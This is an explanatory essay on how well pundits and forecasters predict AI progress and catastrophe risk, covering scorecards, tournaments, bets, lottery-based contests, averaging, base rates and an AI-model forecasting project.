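State of AI Report (2026) counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among the 69 predictions in its annual reports from 2018 to 2025. *Situational Awareness a two-year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, that predicted human-level AI by 2027. It finds three major predictions on track, one clearly wrong (that freely available models would fade) and four undecided. The State of AI Report graded its own predictions, and neither record includes probabilities.

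Like the older scorecards of pundits, these records cover only prominent people, so they can't show whether prominent people forecast better or worse than others. Whoever compiles a list also chooses which statements to include. Epoch AI names two respondents with serious forecasting credentials, Cotra in third place and Peter Wildeford in 14th. Two people picked at random from 421 would both finish in the top 14 about one time in 1,000. But Epoch AI may well have named these two partly because they did well, and a writer with the opposite view could have looked for a famous name near the bottom.

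Even a fair comparison would be hard to interpret because, unlike ordinary pundits, the heads of AI companies see models before the public does and decide what those models work on. Hassabis, for example, knew whether his own company was attempting a Millennium problem. If they forecast AI well, that is probably due more to their position than to their fame or judgement.

### When the trend outruns the consensus

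Tetlock's hedgehogs went wrong mostly by expecting too much change, and the usual lesson is to expect more of the same. This was good advice for most questions in the 2022 tournament, because many concerned unlikely events or things that change slowly. With AI, "more of the same" can mean that test scores stay at their current level or that they keep growing at their current rate. If scores have been doubling every six months, a forecaster who expects them to stay level will be badly wrong, and a forecast of continued doubling may be right even if it looks reckless.

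People also tend to picture steady growth as a straight line. Suppose a score rises from 2% to 4% in six months. Someone who adds two points every six months will predict 10% two years after the first score, while someone who keeps doubling will predict 32%. Todd says he didn't fully appreciate this in early 2025.

His other difficulty was that progress had sped up in 2024 and nobody knew whether that would last. He often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one, which was reasonable. Suppose a score will reach 40% on the old trend and 80% on the new one, and the two are equally likely. A forecaster who says 60% will be 20 points off either way, for a squared error of 400. One who says 80% will have a squared error of either 0 or 1,600, for an average of 800. The cautious forecast has the lower average squared error, but the bold one will be exactly right if the faster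 trend continues.

If the same trend of rapid progress drives the results of ten tests, a cautious forecaster will lose to a bold one on all ten. Those losses are closer to a single mistake repeated ten times than to overwhelming evidence of bad judgement. Someone who always expects rapid change would have won all ten without knowing anything about AI, just as a careless forecaster can predict a crash by luck.

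A cautious forecast becomes harder to defend if it doesn't change when new evidence arrives. If a year's results are four times as likely under the new trend as under the old, the chance that the new trend is real rises from 50% to 80%, and the best forecast in the example rises from 60% to 72%. Todd says he had corrected his mistakes by the end of 2025 and did better afterwards. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, superforecasters on the expert panel also raised their average estimate of AI's impact by 2040, from 7.50 to 7.89 on a ten-point scale where 8 is on a par with electricity. Experts started higher and moved about half as far, from 7.86 to 8.06.

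Forecasts of fast progress typically err by extending a steep curve too far. A test score can't exceed 100%, so its growth has to slow eventually. On SWE-bench Verified, the enthusiasts overshot by seven points and *AI 2027* by more than ten.

### From capabilities to catastrophe

Results from the 2022 tournament do not support the assumption that people who were right about AI's abilities are also right about its dangers. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 settled questions with their estimates of the likelihood of various disasters by 2100, and found correlations close to zero. The most accurate quarter of participants were not consistently more or less worried than the least accurate quarter.

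This is fairly weak evidence that no link exists. Many of the settled questions had nothing to do with AI, and nearly everyone underestimated AI, so there were few accurate AI forecasters to learn from. The survey of enthusiasts is also inconclusive. Three quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to something as bad as extinction, and as a group they predicted test scores well, but Epoch AI doesn't report whether the most worried were the most accurate.

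There is also reason to expect only a weak link, because a forecast of catastrophe depends on both how soon very powerful AI arrives and what happens once it does. Test scores are evidence about the timing, but they provide little evidence about whether developers will be able to control such systems or whether governments will step in. People like LeCun and Yudkowsky disagree most about those two questions.

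The expert panel's median estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 was 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, which gives an idea of how much the speed of progress should matter. A reader who accepted both figures and thought the two cases equally likely would put the risk at 6%. If that reader later came to think rapid progress was 90% likely, the estimate would rise to about 9%. That is a serious increase, but it is still far below Yudkowsky's 95%. Justifying 95% would also require arguments about controlling AI, which test scores can't provide.

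One measurable question more closely related to the danger was whether OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The enthusiasts gave this only a 30% chance, because many doubted that a model could give real help to people with little training. Epoch AI says that they were wrong, and that superforecasters and biologists had made a similar mistake in another study. Even this question covers only what a model could help someone do, not how many people would try or who would stop them.

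The next large group of tournament questions will be resolved in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that human-level AI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists 9%.

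## Ways to make accuracy count for more in public forecasting

Listeners tend to turn against overconfident speakers once they can see the errors, so an obvious remedy is to publish the errors.

### Published scorecards

PunditTracker was a website that graded the predictions of people on television, on radio and in newspapers. Its co-founder appears in KUOW's *Grading The Predictions Of Pundits*. *Welcome to PunditFact* (Sharockman, 2013) explains that the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact started PunditFact in November 2013 to check pundits' statements. Fact-checking helps less with predictions, because nobody can rate a claim about next year's election until next year.

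By the time a forecast can be checked, most people have stopped caring about it. The Week's *Pundits can be wrong, just not boring* quotes the journalist James Surowiecki, who observed that stock analysts are more likely to lose their jobs after mistakes, while the media quickly forget wrong guesses. The economist Robin Hanson gives the only account of why a scorecard for pundits failed. He writes in Cato Unbound's *Who Cares About Forecast Accuracy?* (2011) that a large Washington-area media company had abandoned a big project to collect pundits' records, supposedly because readers weren't interested. Hanson heard this second-hand from a reporter.

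Scorecards also take a long time to distinguish skill from luck. A researcher needs about 200 predictions to have an 80% chance of showing that a pundit who is right 60% of the time does better than chance. The pundits and politicians whom the Hamilton College students graded averaged 18 predictions in 16 months, and at that rate 200 would take nearly 15 years. Pundits who know that someone is keeping score can also protect themselves by saying "might" more often.

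### What tournaments have achieved

In a forecasting tournament, the organisers write the questions and participants have to answer with probabilities, so they can't make vague predictions. The largest tournament began in 2011, when five research teams competed in a programme run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. Philip Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, won.

In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) analysed 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 of the project's volunteers made over three years. The 344 questions included whether the UN General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by the end of September 2011. On average, the volunteers gave a 65.4% probability to the outcome they thought most likely, and they were right 63.3% of the time. They were overconfident by about two percentage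 points, compared with 12 points for the experts in Tetlock's earlier study and an average of nine in a review of other research.

The project assigned volunteers at random to work alone or in online teams of about 15, with or without an hour of training.

| Condition | Average confidence | Correct | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, training | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
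| Team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| Team, training | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

The one-hour training warned volunteers about overconfidence and encouraged them to ask how often similar events had happened before. Its effect lasted the whole forecasting year. But even untrained people working alone were much better calibrated than Tetlock's experts, and Moore and colleagues could not say why. Regular feedback may be the reason, although volunteers with three years' experience were no better calibrated than those with one.

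The volunteers did worst when they claimed to be certain. They did so in 7.8% of forecasts, and only 84% of these came true, compared with 90% of forecasts made with 95% confidence. Claims of certainty were especially unreliable soon after a question opened. The researchers compare such forecasts to swinging for a home run. The project ranked people on leaderboards, so some volunteers may have been gambling on a high place.

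Tournaments may not help famous forecasters as much. The volunteers earned at most a few hundred dollars a year and appeared on the leaderboards under user names. The researchers wrote that these volunteers had "less to gain from grandiose claims and bold assertions" than experts in the media. IARPA also left out events that it thought had less than a 10% or more than a 90% chance of happening, so the results provide little evidence about calibration on rare disasters.

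### Getting numbers from commentators

Tetlock has long wanted to score well-known commentators too, and argued for it in a 2009 essay, "Reading Tarot on K Street". One obstacle is their vague wording. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) note in *Forecasting Tournaments* that "might happen" can mean anything from 10% to 90%, depending on the context. If a pundit says a recession might happen and it does, the Brier score is 0.81 if "might" is read as 10% and 0.01 if it is read as 90%. The score therefore depends as much on how the scorer translates the words into numbers as on the pundit's forecast. It would be fairer to ask pundits for a probability before the event and to report any refusals.

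Tetlock and colleagues propose that rival camps make "reputational bets". The two sides would find questions on which their theories disagree, state their probabilities in advance, and agree how far each result should change their minds. A side that kept losing would find it increasingly hard to claim that its predictions had almost come true or eventually would. The researchers suspect that people in such contests would learn to make more cautious claims, but they had not tested this on celebrities.

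Researchers have tried something similar with people who disagree about AI. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a study that brought together sceptics and people worried about the danger to find questions that would be settled by 2030 and would most change their views about the chance of catastrophe by 2100. The two groups' estimates of that chance were about 20 percentage points apart, and neither group moved much towards the other during the study. The answer to one of the best questions they found would be expected to close the gap by only about one point. Both groups could be well calibrated about the next few years and still disagree about the risk by 2100.

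Well-known people also have reputations to lose, and Hanson expects prestigious academics would demand a high price to compete in public. In Cato Unbound, he adds that the patrons who pay for their research show little interest in funding contests on that scale.

### Public bets

Hanson prefers to use bets. Two people who bet have to define their disagreement clearly enough to settle it later, and the payment leaves a record of who was right. He would like it to be shameful to disagree in public and then avoid a challenge to bet a respectable sum. In 2011 he thought anti-gambling laws were one of the main obstacles.

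Betting markets do the same for large numbers of people. A columnist quoted by Above the Law admitted to writing that the year ought to be all right for the economy if various things didn't go wrong. Traders on Intrade, an Irish betting site, had to choose a price, which implied a 16.9% chance of a US recession in 2013. There was no recession that year. Intrade closed in March 2013 after pressure from financial regulators and a sharp fall in business, according to WFSU (2013).

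A bet is limited evidence of what someone believes, because a person who accepts an even-money bet may think the chance of winning is 51% or 99%. For the bet to be good evidence, the stake also has to be large compared with the value of the publicity. Suppose a pundit privately gives a market crash a 30% chance but bets $1,000 at even odds that it will happen. The expected loss is $400, which is a small price for the publicity if it brings in one extra paid speech. As the calculations on human extinction showed, a bet on AI catastrophe is poor evidence of anything except a very high estimate.

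### Contests that pick the winner by lottery

Ordinary contests reward exaggeration because a small difference in score can decide the whole prize. Witkowski and colleagues prove that this can't be completely cured while the scores alone determine the winner, and propose a lottery in which better scores buy better odds. With n forecasters, each one's chance of winning is

1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others)

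where the score is 1 minus the squared error, so higher is better. They call the method ELF, for Event Lotteries Forecasting.

In the earlier example, a forecaster believes an event is 80% likely and faces a rival who says 90%. If she says 80%, her chance of winning is ½ + ½(0.96 − 0.99) = 48.5% if the event happens and ½ + ½(0.36 − 0.19) = 58.5% if it doesn't. By her own estimate, then, her overall chance is 0.8 × 48.5% + 0.2 × 58.5% = 50.5%. The table compares this with her chance if she exaggerates.

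| Her forecast | Her chance in an ordinary contest | Her chance in the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 50.5% |
| 91% | 80% | 49.9% |
| 100% | 80% | 48.5% |

Saying 91% quadruples her chance in the ordinary contest and slightly lowers it in the lottery. Her forecast can't change her rival's score, so in the lottery she can improve her odds only by improving her own expected Brier score, which is best when she states her belief. A forecast that differs from her belief by d lowers her chance there by d²/n.

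The lottery gives forecasters a reason to be honest, but it often picks someone other than the best forecaster. In a contest with n people, nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, so even a perfect forecaster competing in a group of 100 wins at most 2% of the time. For contests with many questions, Witkowski and colleagues therefore hold a separate lottery on each question and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of questions grows, the best forecaster becomes almost certain to win.

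That number can be large. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021) describes a different method that needs far fewer questions to find a forecaster close to the best. Going from 100 entrants to 10,000 would only double the number of questions needed. But this assumes that the events are independent. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues, 2023) shows that if each event is strongly linked to as many as b others, the number of questions that guarantees a good choice grows with b². Ten such links would mean about 100 times as many questions. Questions about AI progress would be a poor subject for such a contest because they often depend on the same trend.

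Monroe and colleagues suggest a simpler change to ordinary contests. They would show contestants less of the leaderboard, because people who know they are far ahead or far behind have the most reason to misstate their beliefs. Either reform could work on Kaggle but would do little about television, where no organiser controls the prize, although a producer could in principle fill one guest slot a week by lottery.

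### Averaging forecasts and correcting a single one

Readers can also use the average forecast instead of any one person's. Averaging cancels out many individual errors, but not errors that forecasters share, such as the widespread underestimation of AI's progress in mathematics.

An average of probabilities can also be too cautious. Suppose two people start from 50%, find separate and equally good evidence, and each arrive at 70%. Their average is 70%, but someone who had seen both pieces would multiply the odds (7 to 3, twice) and get 84%. The Good Judgment Project therefore pushed its averages towards 0% or 100%, and Tetlock and colleagues credit the method with a 35% improvement over plain averaging. But if both people had read the same article, 70% would be right. The AI researchers who give high estimates of the chance of catastrophe have mostly read the same arguments, so there is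 little reason to push their average higher.

The usual advice for a single overconfident pundit is the reverse, to move the probability towards 50%. This works well for events that are about as likely as not. When Tetlock's experts were 90% confident, they were right about 70% of the time, so moving those forecasts halfway to 50% would have corrected their overconfidence.

Forecasts of rare events can be badly wrong. Of the disasters to which Tetlock's "doomsters" gave an average probability of 70%, only 12% happened. If a reader had known from history that such disasters happen about 10% of the time, that rate would have been a much more accurate forecast.

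| Forecast for every event | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 70%, as the doomsters said on average | 0.44 |
| 60%, halfway to 50% | 0.34 |
| 40%, halfway to the 10% base rate | 0.18 |
| 10%, ignoring the doomsters | 0.11 |

A base rate is how often similar events have happened in the past. Moving towards 50% helped a little here because the doomsters' forecasts were so far above it. The same rule makes a forecast worse when it is already low. Moving halfway to 50% would turn Hubinger's 10% for human extinction into 30%, and the 0.01% attributed to LeCun into 25%. A 50% chance is also not a neutral starting point for a catastrophe. If ten independent dangers each had a 50% chance of ending humanity this century, humanity would have about a one in 1,000 chance of surviving them all.

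Forecasters need to count the right events when they calculate a base rate. Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters, estimated the chance of a pandemic that kills more than a million people in a year, adjusting past death tolls for population size. Deaths exceeded that level in 12 of the last 100 years but rose past it only four times, because pandemics last several years. Counting those four times gives a 33.5% chance of a new pandemic of this size within a decade, while wrongly counting all 12 years would give 72%. The group then considered reasons to lower the estimate, such as better treatments, and reasons to raise it, such as people's reluctance to accept restrictions again after COVID.

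No such count exists for AI. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that extinction caused by AI is so unlike anything in the past that nobody can work out its odds from past cases. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, agrees that superhuman AI has no real precedent but still collects possible comparisons because some forecasters consider them the best place to start. These comparisons can keep a reader from starting at 50%, but they can't show whether 1% or 10% is closer.

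### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

A newer project, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), uses AI models to forecast the danger from AI. Each week, several models search the web, then submit probabilities with their reasons and main sources, and AIRO publishes the median. It launched in September 2026 with four models, all from OpenAI or Anthropic: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.

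The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports the first results, along with human experts' answers to similar questions in May and June.

| Event that kills at least 10% of humanity | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI, according to AIRO | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| Caused by AI, according to experts | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| From any cause, according to AIRO | 1.1% | 8.5% | 19% |
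| From any cause, according to experts | Not given | 4.2% | 10% |

If AI's abilities in March 2027 turn out to be at the high end of the models' forecasts, the estimated probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 would rise by a factor of 1.42, from 0.47% to about 0.67%.

Most usefully, AIRO also forecasts smaller losses from cyberattacks, epidemics and AI systems that misbehave. One threshold is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. People could score these forecasts, and Harford thinks the smaller losses might also reveal something about the larger risks. But forecasts can define a disaster differently. AIRO's threshold equates a death with $2.2 million in damage, while a prediction market question described in *Probability of AI-caused disaster* uses $10 million. An accident that killed 100 people would therefore count as a $220 million disaster under AIRO's definition and a $1 billion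 disaster under the market's.

A good record on small disasters would not prove that the 6% estimate is right. The sceptics and worriers in the adversarial collaboration looked hard for early events that would settle their argument and found almost none. AI models' strong results on ForecastBench don't prove it either, because that test can't include catastrophes that have never happened. The four models also disagree, with estimates for 2050 ranging from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra.

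The models don't benefit from fame, but their forecasts may largely repeat what people have written. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, gave 241 models the question from the 2023 survey of AI researchers. The models' median answer was 10%. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8% for the models and from 0% to 70% for the researchers. The models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations. Kauk concludes that the answers are probably not independent judgements and may suggest a consensus that doesn't exist among people. AIRO's models can look up Hinton's and Amodei's figures before they answer, so a reader who averages AIRO with those figures may be counting the same opinions twice.

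Even the launch post misreports one of those figures, describing Amodei's 25% as the chance of human extinction within a few decades.

### Whether audiences want accuracy

Hanson doubts that any of these devices will be widely adopted, because he thinks few people choose forecasters for their accuracy. In his Cato Unbound essay, he says that companies he approached about internal betting markets usually accepted that the markets were cheap and would improve their forecasts, but still turned them down. He adds that television stations don't usually pick weather forecasters for accuracy either.

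He argues that pundits serve other purposes. They entertain people, give them something to discuss, and let them associate themselves with someone impressive who shares their outlook. Hedgehogs do this well because a person with one big idea is easy to understand. Managers also have reasons to avoid accurate forecasts. If a project fails, a record showing that respected colleagues doubted it can hurt its manager, and an overconfident boss who promises too much may get more work out of a team.

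Hanson's evidence is mostly anecdotal, and the experiments in which listeners turned against advisers after seeing them make mistakes suggest that people care about accuracy when they can see it. Some buyers of forecasts care a great deal, such as IARPA, which stopped funding the other four teams two years into its tournament because the Good Judgment Project's forecasts were so much better. But IARPA set up the tournament to find accurate forecasts, whereas a television viewer who picks the wrong pundit usually loses nothing.

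Hanson does see some hope, because people claim to care about accuracy and might be embarrassed if others could see how little they care. He compares this to punctuality. In some cultures, people kept arriving late long after clocks had become reliable, because nobody thought less of them for it. Similarly, he expects better records of pundits' forecasts to change little until audiences think less of pundits with bad records.
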